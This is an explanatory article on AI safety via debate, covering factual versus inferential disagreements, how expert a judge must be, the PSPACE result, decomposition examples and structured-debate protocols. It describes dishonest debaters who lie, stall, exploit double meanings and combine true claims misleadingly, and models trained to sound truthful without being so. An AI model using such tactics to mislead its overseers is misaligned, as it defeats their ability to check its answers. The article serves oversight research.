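# Can debate settle disagreements about inference, and how expert must the judge be?

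## Disagreements about facts, disagreements about inference, and the judge's task

Debate is a proposed method for training and checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which wins. *AI safety via debate* (2018) introduced the idea. Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that debate would help a judge get correct answers to questions too hard for the judge alone. Whether that works may depend on what the two sides disagree about. If they dispute a fact, one of them can often show it to the judge. If they accept the same facts but disagree about what follows from them, showing the facts won't settle the dispute, so the judge has to reason. How well the judge must reason, compared with the debaters, is still an open question.

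### How a debate works

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each has a reason to expose mistakes in the other's case. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as Go and chess programs do. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate, and the hope is that it gives the answer it could have defended in one.

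Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look like the right choice. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali wins if the first has no answer.

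In a debate about a holiday, the debaters follow one line of objection and reply through an enormous tree of possible ones, so they never list everything that matters. The judge treats the outcome as evidence about the rest of the tree, because a skilled opponent would have raised a better objection to Bali if there had been one. This reasoning depends on how good the opponent is. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human participants while at OpenAI, said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that a single transcript supports an answer only if we assume the other debater brought up the relevant criticisms.

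All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent under attack from an opponent who knows just as much, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. *The limits of AI safety via debate*, a forum post that began as a criticism of the method, reports that the researcher Rohin Shah persuaded its author that refuting a lie is easier than it looks. The refuter can keep pointing out flaws without immediately offering a rival theory. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, and it could hold for some questions and judges but not others. Training debaters to win also trains them to tell the truth if honesty is the winning strategy, as it is where the claim holds, but could make them very good liars where it fails.

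In the original proposal, each debater picks its own answer, and the two may agree. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, with one debater arguing for the correct answer (the honest debater) and the other for a wrong one (the dishonest debater), so that they can count how often the judge picks correctly.

### Supervising a system that knows more than the judge

Much of the interest in debate comes from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI assistants. People score or rank a model's outputs, and developers then train the model to produce outputs that people score highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters can't tell true outputs from false ones, this teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. The problem gets worse as models improve. *Writeup*,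 a progress report on early debate experiments, gives the example of an AI with superhuman knowledge of physics, for which human ratings would be a poor reward even if they work well for present systems.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how a weaker supervisor can check a stronger system. Barnes described a demanding goal, which is that an overseer should be able to extract all of a model's knowledge. The overseer could then catch deception, or a plan with consequences that people would object to, by asking the model about it.

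Irving and colleagues use the board game Go to explain why a weaker judge might manage this. A novice shown a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply, and the two can continue to the end of the game, when the novice can count the score without having evaluated any of the moves. Irving and colleagues support the analogy with a result from complexity theory, which shows that, under idealised assumptions, a judge limited to quick checks can settle far harder questions through debate than alone.

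To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single adviser, who has access to the evidence, argues for one answer; the judge asks questions and then decides. In their version, the adviser has an even chance of being assigned the correct answer or the wrong one. They meant it as a worst case of training from human feedback, one that deliberately includes the dishonesty a model might otherwise acquire by accident. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone who asks a chatbot a question and has to decide whether to accept the reply is also in a consultancy. The chatbot, however, is presumably wrong less than half the time.

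Consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which compares oversight methods using large language models (LLMs) in every role, acknowledges this and adds open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. For the same reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy as its main baseline. A claim that debate beats consultancy therefore means little unless the reader knows which version was tested.

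### Two engineers and a bridge

Suppose three gauges on a bridge beam measure strain, the amount by which the steel stretches or shortens under load. Two engineers might disagree about what the middle gauge read, one saying high and the other normal. Anyone who can read a number can settle this by checking the log or the gauge. This is a factual disagreement, one that ends once someone shows an observation, a quotation or a measurement.

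In the other version, the engineers accept all three gauge readings, which are high, and agree that the day was hot and the traffic heavy. One concludes that the beam is failing. The other thinks a sound beam could easily give such readings on such a day. Showing them the gauges again would not help, because the engineers disagree about the support relation, which is how the premises bear on the conclusion, whether as proof or as evidence. This is an inferential disagreement. The first engineer might try to add the missing link as a premise, "if three gauges read high, the beam is failing." The second will then reject that premise, and no instrument on the bridge measures whether it is true.

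This matters for debate because the judge needs something to check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay that called for experiments on human judges, gives the example of a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge hasn't. No amount of argument will help that judge work out how the coin landed. In the bridge case, the judge has plenty of facts to check, but both engineers already accept them, so checking them favours neither side.

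### Logic, weight and framework

People who agree on the facts can still part ways in at least three places.

The engineers may disagree about logic, that is, about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose the first engineer argues that failing beams give high strain readings, this beam gives high strain readings, and so this beam is failing. The conclusion doesn't follow, since sound beams might give high readings too. A judge who has never heard of strain can see the mistake by swapping in familiar words: dogs have four legs and this animal has four legs, but it may be a cat.

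An argument that fails as proof may still be good evidence, and the engineers may then disagree about how strong it is. How strongly three high readings point to a failing beam depends on how often failing beams of this type produce them and how often sound ones do. The judge can't work this out from the form of the argument. Irving and colleagues saw that this kind of evidence could cause trouble in their game, where a debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's points, even though a case built from several weak pieces of evidence can survive the loss of one. They suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated it. They wanted experiments before trusting this, noting that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

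The engineers may instead disagree about the framework for interpreting the facts. One treats the beam as a separate member and compares its strain with what the steel can bear. The other analyses the whole bridge, where neighbouring members take up load as one beam gives way, which makes the same readings look less alarming. Both may calculate correctly. Barnes gave a similar case from physics, in which one debater trusts an analysis based on conservation of energy and the other trusts one based on forces. Neither has a logical argument for the choice, but each has tried many problems and found that one approach tended to work.

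Courts regularly hear experts who agree on the data but disagree about what it means. Dwyer (2008), in *Making sense of expert disagreement*, finds that when experts draw inferences from facts, they disagree mainly about which set of generalizations (a "theoretical framework") to apply and how to apply it. Disputes about logic and disputes about weight would both be disagreements about how to apply a framework. The two are worth separating when studying debate, because a layperson can sometimes check logic from its form alone but can hardly ever check weight that way.

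### When a further observation is possible

The boundary between factual and inferential disagreement can move during an argument. Suppose the second engineer asks whether the three gauges share a calibration. If a technician set them all against the same faulty reference, they share its error, and three readings are worth little more than one. The engineers had been disagreeing about how much weight to give the evidence. Now much of their disagreement depends on a calibration record, which a debater can show the judge if it exists.

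A capable debater would look for moves like this. Many inferential disagreements, pressed hard enough, may come down to some record or measurement that neither side had thought to mention, which would be good news for debate. But the new fact doesn't always finish the argument. Suppose the record confirms that the gauges share a calibration. The first engineer may answer that the readings have been climbing all week, which a constant calibration error wouldn't explain. The engineers' dispute is then better informed, but it is still about weight. A disagreement is factual only if both sides would accept that the observation settles it.

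Sometimes there is nothing further to observe. The record is lost, the contractor has scrapped the gauges, and the city has to decide tonight whether to close the bridge. Each engineer relies on a sense of how often gauges go wrong together, acquired from working on many bridges. Barnes thought that debate handles this sort of knowledge badly. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout its training. To defend the rule in a debate, it would have to show how well the rule did on all those past cases, and an efficient system won't have kept that information. So the judge hears both debaters appeal to experience in support of opposite conclusions, and must either assess directly how well the evidence supports each conclusion or find some reason to trust one debater more.

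Not every experiment tests this harder situation. Irving and colleagues proposed imitating debaters who think better than the judge by giving debaters information the judge lacks. Michael and colleagues did this by hiding a story from the judge. Elasky and colleagues show the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer, so a debater's advantage has to come from reasoning.

### Five levels of judge

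The word "expert" is too vague to describe what a judge might need to be, so this reference uses its own scale, given below. The scale describes what a judge can do on a particular question, so the same person may be at level 4 on a question about bridges and level 1 on one about quantum mechanics.

| Level | What the judge can do | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the form of a short argument that contains unfamiliar terms | Sees that "failing beams read high" doesn't make every beam that reads high a failing one |
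| 2 | Understand the terms and follow an expert's explanation | Knows what strain and calibration are, and can follow why a shared calibration might matter |
| 3 | Confirm a flaw once someone points it out | Hears that the gauges share a calibration, and works out that the first engineer has counted much the same evidence three times |
| 4 | Answer the question, or find the flaw, unaided and as well as the debaters | Thinks of the calibration without a prompt |
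| 5 | Do so better than the debaters | Notices a problem that both engineers missed |

Level 1 requires surprisingly little expertise from the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows basic mathematics but nothing about the field in question. This judge can still rule on one step of a proof full of technical words, because the step follows from statements that both debaters accept. They expect readers to be uneasy about this, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

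A level 3 judge can test whether an alleged flaw is real, whereas a level 2 judge may follow two rival experts' explanations and find both convincing. Elasky and colleagues saw something close to this difference in AI judges of programming and logic problems. In their debates, a critic agreed or disagreed with a proposed answer. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. Because there were only five pairings, and the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent, we can't tell how much each contributed.

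The difference between levels 3 and 4 is the difference between checking an answer and finding one. For example, checking a proposed pair of large prime factors is easy because it only takes multiplication, but finding them from their product can be extremely hard. Debate relies on a similar gap, since the debaters search and the judge checks what they find.

None of the levels is defined by qualifications, and there is some evidence that claimed expertise is a poor guide to how well someone judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates, most of which the experimenters had manipulated to exploit a bias. Accuracy did not rise with any measure of the judges' self-reported expertise, and the judges who felt most confident were right less than half the time. People are not very good at rating their own expertise, so real command of a subject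 might have helped more than these answers suggest. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had already warned that judging ability may be distinct from knowledge of a field, and might carry over to new subjects where that knowledge doesn't. It also conjectured, labelling this as intuition, that debate corrects the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and magnifies the errors of those below it.

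A factual disagreement about a gauge reading requires little expertise from the judge, who only has to understand the words and look at the number. The level required for an inferential disagreement is much less clear, and it matters whether it is 3 or 4, because a judge at level 4 could answer the question as well as the debaters without hearing them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes the same point about experiments, that asking direct questions is enough unless the debaters know more than the judge. Debate would still save such a judge time. An engineer who needs a week to work through the bridge's files might need an hour once two debaters have narrowed the dispute to the calibration record, which is useful, particularly where engineers are scarce. But this only speeds up work that experts could already do, and people wanted debate for the questions that experts can't answer however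 long they take.

Level 4 is also defined relative to the debaters, so an engineer who matches today's systems will drop below it as the systems improve, even if the engineer's own skills don't decline. A judge who can confirm a flaw once someone points it out might remain useful for much longer, provided that the debaters can keep reducing their disagreements to flaws small enough for the judge to check.

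## The view that the judge need only check one small step

If the debaters can keep reducing their disagreement, the judge may never have to assess a whole argument and may need very little expertise. This hope depends on decomposition, which means breaking a claim into smaller claims until the judge can check one of them. The judge's ruling on that last claim, called the final step, decides the debate. Decomposition can apply to inferences as well as to facts that one side can show the judge. If two mathematicians accept the same axioms but disagree about whether a proof works, they must disagree about some line of it, and a judge who can rule on that line may not need to follow the rest.

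### Debate and PSPACE

The main support for this view is the theorem from complexity theory that Irving and colleagues used to back up their Go analogy. Their proof replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that takes a question and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists treat this as a rough standard for practical computation. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

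Alone, H can answer only the questions in P, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. If one debater can submit evidence, H can also answer questions in NP, the class where a yes answer has a proof that is quick to check. Adding an opponent lets H answer more questions. The first debater makes a statement x, the second replies with y, and the answer is yes if some x makes H output yes for every y. Logicians write this as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each extra turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can answer the questions in PSPACE, the class that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

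An algorithm can reuse its memory, so a small memory can support a very long computation. A thousand bits can pass through 2^1000 different states. PSPACE therefore includes predicting the state of a deterministic physical system after exponentially many steps, as long as its description stays short, and determining who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that a debate with polynomially many turns gives the right answer when each debater makes the best available move at every turn.

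The proof is short because it starts from a textbook result, that every problem in PSPACE amounts to asking whether a formula of this alternating kind is true:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

The debater arguing for yes picks the value of the variable after each ∃, and the debater arguing for no picks the value of the variable after each ∀. If the formula is true, the first debater always has a choice that keeps it true, whatever the opponent has picked, and H outputs yes at the end. If the formula is false, the second debater can keep it false in the same way. So the debater with the correct answer wins under optimal play, and H examines only one sequence of choices out of exponentially many.

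*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why the textbook result holds and why the judge need only check one small step. Suppose a computer with a modest memory runs for 2^1000 steps, and one debater makes a false claim about how the run ends. That debater must state what the memory contained halfway through. At least one half of the claimed run must then contain an error, so the opponent picks that half, and the first debater must state what the memory contained at its midpoint. After a thousand halvings, only two successive states of the memory remain, and the judge checks whether the first leads to the second.

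Nobody has actually proved that PSPACE contains anything outside P, though nearly every specialist believes that it does. There is also an upper limit. *Writeup* points out that debate in this form can't go beyond PSPACE, because an algorithm could solve the whole game by searching through the possible transcripts one at a time, using no more memory than one transcript needs. (Cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of the opponent, raises the limit.)

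The theorem lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, but in real debates we have to use people or existing models. Irving and colleagues infer that there must be some threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and they leave open whether people are above it. They present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem also idealises the debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) observes that the original framework needs an honest debater who can simulate exponentially many steps. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper on checking a single model without an opponent, objects that real debaters may not be equally able.

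### Counting primes by halving

If the debaters are as capable as the theorem assumes, the judge has very little to do. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes, the whole numbers above 1 that divide evenly only by 1 and themselves. There are 82,025 primes up to 2^20 (1,048,576). Suppose the dishonest debater claims there are 82,026. The judge can't count them all, and the false figure looks as plausible as the true one.

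The dishonest debater must next say how many of these primes lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the number in the upper half. The true figures are 43,390 and 38,635. The two claimed figures must add up to 82,026, so at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the dishonest debater claims 43,391 for the lower half, which is one too many. The honest debater picks that half, and the dishonest debater has to split it again. The true figures for its two quarters are 23,000 and 20,390. The dishonest debater claims 23,000 and 20,391, and the honest debater picks the upper of the two.

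If the dishonest debater counts one prime too many in a range, the count for at least one half of that range must also be wrong. Claiming three too many in one half and two too few in the other gives the honest debater two errors to choose from. Twenty halvings reduce the range to one number, and by then the dishonest debater might be claiming that 364,807 is prime, when it equals 601 × 607.

The judge had to add and subtract, keep track of which range was in dispute, know what a prime is and test one number. A judge who tried dividing by each prime in turn would reach the factor 601 on the 110th attempt, but if the honest debater names the two factors, the judge only has to multiply them. The judge also had to understand that the primes in a range are those in its lower half plus those in its upper half. The judge relied on this one inference in all twenty rounds, and it is simple enough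 for a child to accept.

Neither debater had evidence to reveal. Both accepted the definition of a prime but disagreed about what followed from it, so the disagreement was inferential, and a judge who knew school arithmetic settled it. The judge still had to be at level 3 on the question, but decomposition made the flaw so small that confirming it took no special knowledge. A hundred halvings would likewise reduce a dispute about the primes up to 2^100, of which there are more than 10^28, to a single number of at most 31 digits.

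Halving works here because an error in the total must appear in some part. In other problems, every part can look fine even when the whole is wrong. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulation with random noise, where a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that each step is plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Similarly, if a debater describes a hundred coin tosses that all came up heads, the judge will find nothing strange about any one toss. An honest debater can sometimes point to a quantity that drifts too far in one direction, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such a sign always exists. They left open the problem of how to design a natural debate for random processes.

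### A step full of unfamiliar words

The judge knows the words used in counting primes. Irving and colleagues imagine a harder case, a proof that runs to thousands of pages and is full of technical words. One debater says that the proof first goes wrong at a particular lemma. The other replies that this lemma follows from an earlier theorem by a certain definition. They continue until they disagree about only one inference.

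The example inference comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies the relations between kinds of structure. The debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. But one of them denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who understands none of these terms can swap in familiar ones. If the champion is the youngest child of a queen, there is only one queen, and a queen has only one youngest child, then there is only one champion. The debater who denied the conclusion loses, and can't go back and attack an earlier statement because they already said the conclusion was the first mistake.

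The judge has the right result but has probably misunderstood it. When mathematicians say that left adjoints are unique, they mean unique up to isomorphism. There may be many of them, but they all have the same structure, and one can translate exactly between any two. For example, a free functor can turn a set into a group, which is a collection of things with an operation such as addition. From a set with one member, it may produce the whole numbers, positive and negative, under addition, or the powers of two (…, ½, 1, 2, 4, …) under multiplication. These groups have different members, but adding 3 and 4 to get 7 in the first corresponds to multiplying 8 by 16 to get 128 in the second.

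A dishonest debater could use this later in the debate to argue that because the free functor is unique, any two versions of it produce the same group, so every member of the first group is a member of the second. This looks just as logical as the step that the judge has already approved, and it leads to the conclusion that 3 is a power of two. Here the judge would notice the error, because the conclusion is absurd to anyone who knows what powers are. In most of category theory, a false conclusion like this wouldn't look absurd to an outsider, and a judge who checks only the form of an argument can't see that "unique" has changed its meaning.

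The honest debater can ask both sides to replace "unique" with its definition everywhere. The premise then means that the two groups have the same structure, while the dishonest debater's conclusion requires them to have the same members. If the debaters disagree about the definition, one of them can show the judge a textbook. But the judge now has to understand the difference between having the same structure and having the same members, which is a small part of level 2. A level 1 judge is enough only after the debaters have removed such double meanings, and finding them takes someone who knows the field.

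Long debates add another problem. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory this needn't matter, just as a novice can score a game of Go without following all of the play. But they suspect that people who judged this way would make more mistakes. Such a judge could easily fail to notice that a word means one thing in the fifth statement and another in the ninetieth.

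### Making the inference itself a subject of debate

*Writeup*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes an effort to get human debaters to decompose arguments. When they let debaters write freely, the dishonest debater often dodged questions or kept repeating the most attractive part of the case, and the honest debater couldn't keep the discussion on the flaw. So they introduced structured debates, in which the debaters pick one claim and recurse, making it the subject of a new round under the same rules.

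In each round, both debaters make an argument of two to four short claims, totalling at most 250 characters. Each may then object to any of the opponent's claims, or to the way the claims fit together. The opponent either concedes an objection or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The debate ends when neither debater challenges an objection or after a fixed number of rounds, and the judge's verdict on the last round decides the debate. The judge may look back at earlier rounds only to find out what the words in the last one mean. Barnes and Christiano wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time with at most ten minutes to read and decide. To be cautious, they let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

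Their own small example also involves primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight), then that five of them are up to 10 (four are), and then that two lie between 5 and 10. If "between" excludes 5, the last claim is false, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If it includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice, since it is also one of the three primes up to 5. The error is then in how the claims are combined, and an honest debater who could only attack claims one by one would find nothing to attack.

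Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe a general remedy for arguments whose claims are all correct but misleading in combination. They add a "meta-question" to each round, "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" If the opponent's claims are true but don't support the opponent's answer, the honest debater picks the meta-question, and the next round is about whether the claims support the answer. The meta-question is worded in terms of which answer is better because people often can't agree on what it takes for a claim to be true. This wording also suits arguments that fall short of proof, since an answer can be better supported without being certain.

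The engineers from the first section could use this procedure. The first engineer claims that three gauges read high, and that failing beams of this type read high. The second engineer accepts both claims, picks the meta-question, and in the next round points out that the gauges share a calibration. The judge may know nothing about strain gauges, but can see that agreement among three clocks is little evidence that they are right if someone set them all by the same clock. The disagreement about how much weight to give the evidence has become a claim that the engineers can debate, and the debate ends in an inference that the judge already makes about clocks.

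### The Tortoise's objection

If debaters can always turn an inference into another claim, it isn't obvious why the debate should ever stop. Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) illustrates this problem. The Tortoise accepts two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It doesn't accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this but still doesn't accept the conclusion. It now wants a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing down premises. The list has passed a thousand, and the Tortoise expects several million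 more.

A dishonest debater could behave like the Tortoise, accepting every claim and picking the meta-question again in every round. Barnes and Christiano dealt with a cruder version, in which the dishonest debater keeps raising the same question so that the debate never reaches a claim the judge can understand. They made debaters give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If one is willing, that debater chooses what to discuss next, and if both are, one of them is picked at random to choose. This gives a stalling debater a reason to stop, but it doesn't ensure that the judge can rule on the claim they have reached by then.

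The better reply is that the recursion stops at an inference the judge already accepts. Unlike Achilles, who has to persuade the Tortoise, a debater has to persuade only the judge. A judge who sees that the conclusion follows from the first two premises can rule against the debater who keeps asking for more. The judge must be able to draw the inference, and no number of extra premises could replace that ability. The algorithm H in the theorem has this ability from the start, since it applies its rules.

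On this view, human judges must at least be able to recognise a simple valid inference and reject an invalid one that resembles it, even when they dislike the conclusion. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than by whether it follows. They suggest that it might help to train judges, take a majority vote of several, and give more weight to people who judge well.

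The judge also has to interpret what the debaters leave undisputed. In the structured debates, Barnes and Christiano told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and so to accept any claim on which both agreed. Judges therefore did not have to weigh the two cases as a whole. Concessions are harder to interpret. If a debate ended early, the judge was to assume that any objection a debater had conceded would probably have held up. *Writeup* acknowledges that this rule is almost certainly wrong, because debaters concede and object for tactical reasons. For example, a dishonest debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning has reason to make any objection with a better than 10 per cent chance of success.

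For formal mathematics, we have good reason to expect the recursion to reach an inference that the judge accepts, because every step of a formal proof applies one of a few rules, and a judge who has mastered them can check any step. Barnes and Christiano were fairly confident that debate would work there, and tested it on physics puzzles because they wanted to study less formal reasoning. We have no comparable guarantee for arguments from evidence. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising over data, and say that debate is for checking the first kind. They thought it plausible that much of what a model knows is supported by an argument whose every step a person could understand, though the argument may be enormously long.

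The engineers' dispute fits this description if it depends on something like the clocks. But it could instead depend on how often a structurally sound beam would give readings this high on a hot day with heavy traffic. If one engineer thinks such readings are common and the other thinks they are rare, the judge has no ready inference for deciding between them, and another round on the meta-question may produce only more claims about how common the readings are.

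### How little the judge has to read

When decomposition works, it can greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced a measure of this called debate query complexity, which is the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) the judge must look at, in the question and transcript together, to be sure of the right answer when the honest debater plays well. The transcript can be any length.

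Their method uses the fact that any computation on inputs of a fixed length corresponds to a circuit of logic gates. A gate takes in two bits and outputs one; an AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. One debater writes down the output of every gate in the circuit. If the final answer is wrong, at least one gate's output doesn't match its inputs, and the opponent gives that gate's number. The judge reads the number, then looks up the output and the two inputs. In a circuit with 2^20 gates, about a million, it takes 20 bits to write the gate's number, so the judge reads 23 bits altogether. In general a circuit with s gates requires at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, and doubling the computation adds only one. (The paper's term for this method is cross-examination, but it doesn't involve questioning copies of a debater.)

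The same method works on the judge's own calculations. If the judge would have to read a long transcript and do a lengthy calculation to find the winner, one debater can write out the calculation gate by gate, and the opponent can point to an error in it. A judge can therefore settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so such a judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial-length string of advice that can depend on the length of the question but not on its content.

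Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that the judge can't manage with much less. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one in light of those before, could reach only about a million different bits across all possible sequences of choices. So if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read at least about 20, and choosing them at random saves almost nothing. Their conclusion that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however hard it is, is too optimistic as a general figure, because "grows with the logarithm" leaves out a constant factor. If finding the winner takes a circuit with n³ gates, where n is the number of bits in the question, their method has the judge read about 63 bits, which is still very few.

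None of this measures how skilled the judge has to be. Every query counts the same, which is reasonable for a logic gate because the judge can check it against a four-row table. In a debate between engineers, one query might take only a glance at a number, while another, such as whether two bridges are similar enough to compare, could take an expert all afternoon.

The method also works only if we can write the judge's procedure as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't exploit, when the debaters have limited computing power, and when the answer depends on human values. We can also write a bad procedure as a circuit as easily as a sound one. Suppose the judge's procedure treats each high gauge reading as independent evidence that the beam is failing. The second engineer could win only by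 finding a gate where the first had applied the procedure incorrectly, and there may be no such gate. The judge would then read a few dozen bits and conclude that the beam is failing, unless someone who knew about calibration had corrected the procedure beforehand.

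## The view that the judge must understand the experts' concepts

That procedure lacks the concept of a shared calibration, which a judge can learn by comparing the gauges with clocks. Critics of decomposition doubt that every concept has such an everyday counterpart. If some don't, nobody can restate the inferences that depend on them in terms a layperson already understands. Splitting those inferences into smaller steps wouldn't help, because even a very short step can mean nothing to the judge.

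When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they expected sophisticated arguments to depend on concepts that the judge can't understand. If the debaters use a concept by following fixed rules, the judge can check that they followed the rules, as in the category-theory example. But people constantly reason with concepts that nobody has reduced to rules. For example, lawyers argue about whether a landlord gave reasonable notice. Experienced lawyers can often predict what a court will decide, but no procedure determines from the facts of a case whether the notice was reasonable. A judge who doesn't know how lawyers use the word can't check whether they are using it correctly.

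The judge may also lack a whole way of reasoning. Irving and colleagues give the example of probability, which a judge may need to understand to correctly assess an argument from several pieces of evidence. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. One debater says that a patient who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease. This sounds like a trick to a judge who has never seen such a calculation, while the opponent's figure of 95 per cent sounds like common sense. The honest debater can explain the answer by counting, since among a thousand people one is ill and about fifty others test positive. Irving and colleagues worried that AI systems might use methods of reasoning as unfamiliar to us as probability is to this judge. A debater would first have to convince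 the judge that those methods were sound, which might be impossible.

They noted that their theorem suggests the opposite, since under simple conditions a sufficiently sophisticated judge can overcome these difficulties. They weren't sure the result would extend to reasoning that is powerful but informal, or to judges who can't formalise their own criteria. They thought a debate would do no harm if it ended in an honest admission that the question was too hard, but that a successful lie could be disastrous.

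### A box that never runs out of electricity

Rohin Shah defended decomposition against this kind of objection in an online exchange with a critic who writes as bhauth. In the critic's example, an inventor has built a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You have to debate the inventor in front of your boss, who thinks the box works. You say that perpetual motion machines are known to be impossible, but your boss doesn't know what those are or why they're impossible. The inventor plugs in an appliance and shows that the box produces a little electricity, which your boss finds very convincing.

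You and the inventor both accept the demonstration, so your disagreement is inferential. Testing other machines may not settle it. The inventor can point to the sun, which has given off energy for as long as anyone has watched it, and then to the stars, and it would take too long for your boss to wait for them to burn out.

Shah first replied that the demonstration is weak evidence, because a box that could make only a limited amount of electricity would have passed it too. Following this argument takes very little physics. He also thought the debaters could break down the stronger claim, that a machine can't make endless electricity, until they reached an experiment your boss could perform.

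The critic doubted this, because drawing so general a conclusion from a practical number of experiments takes abstractions that your boss doesn't understand. Among them are potential energy, entropy and Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries in the laws of physics. Without such abstractions, you would have to consider every possible type of machine separately. Shah agreed but didn't see why that mattered. He broke the argument into four claims:

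1. Energy can't be created or destroyed, only changed from one form into another.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box has no infinite source of energy.
4. If the first three claims are true, the box can't produce an infinite amount of electricity.

The inventor has to reject at least one of these. The debaters then argue about one of the rejected claims and ignore the rest. Shah stressed that your boss doesn't have to understand the claims the debate leaves out, since the verdict doesn't depend on ruling on them.

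How much this helps depends on which claim the inventor rejects. A level 1 judge could rule on the fourth, which is a matter of form, and opening the box might settle a dispute about the third. But a clever inventor will accept the last three claims and reject only the first. The debate must then turn to the conservation of energy, the hardest concept involved, and agreement on the other three claims doesn't help your boss.

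Shah expected even this claim to break down fairly quickly into simpler claims: scientists have tested the principle many times, the confirming results outweigh the others, the consensus is overwhelming, theory supports the principle, and together these justify high confidence. The critic then asked what happens if your boss wants to know what energy is, or what conservation means, and can't follow any answer.

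The critic also said that the first claim isn't correct, because of E = mc². Physicists would answer that energy is conserved once mass counts as a form of it. But a dishonest inventor could exploit the ambiguity by saying that the sun turns mass into energy, so nature does create energy, and the box does the same on a smaller scale. You could ask your boss to think of energy as money in an account, from which nobody can withdraw more than went in. The sun's mass is then part of an enormous balance that the sun is spending. This takes a minute to explain, and it brings your boss to level 2, perhaps even to level 3 on whether the sun is a counterexample, but it gives your boss no reason to believe that energy is always conserved.

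Scientific consensus would be a reason for the judge to accept a claim, but it may not exist when an AI system knows things that no authority the judge trusts has accepted. Shah thought that a larger debate could probably manage without appeals to authority, but he found it harder to imagine how that debate would go because he didn't know in enough detail why physicists believe in conservation of energy.

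He did not claim that debate would work if your boss could never grasp the concepts. On his account, debate meant to keep working however capable the debaters become depends on universality, the assumption that a judge who reasons well enough can understand any concept, given enough time and explanation. Similarly, a cheap laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough memory and time.

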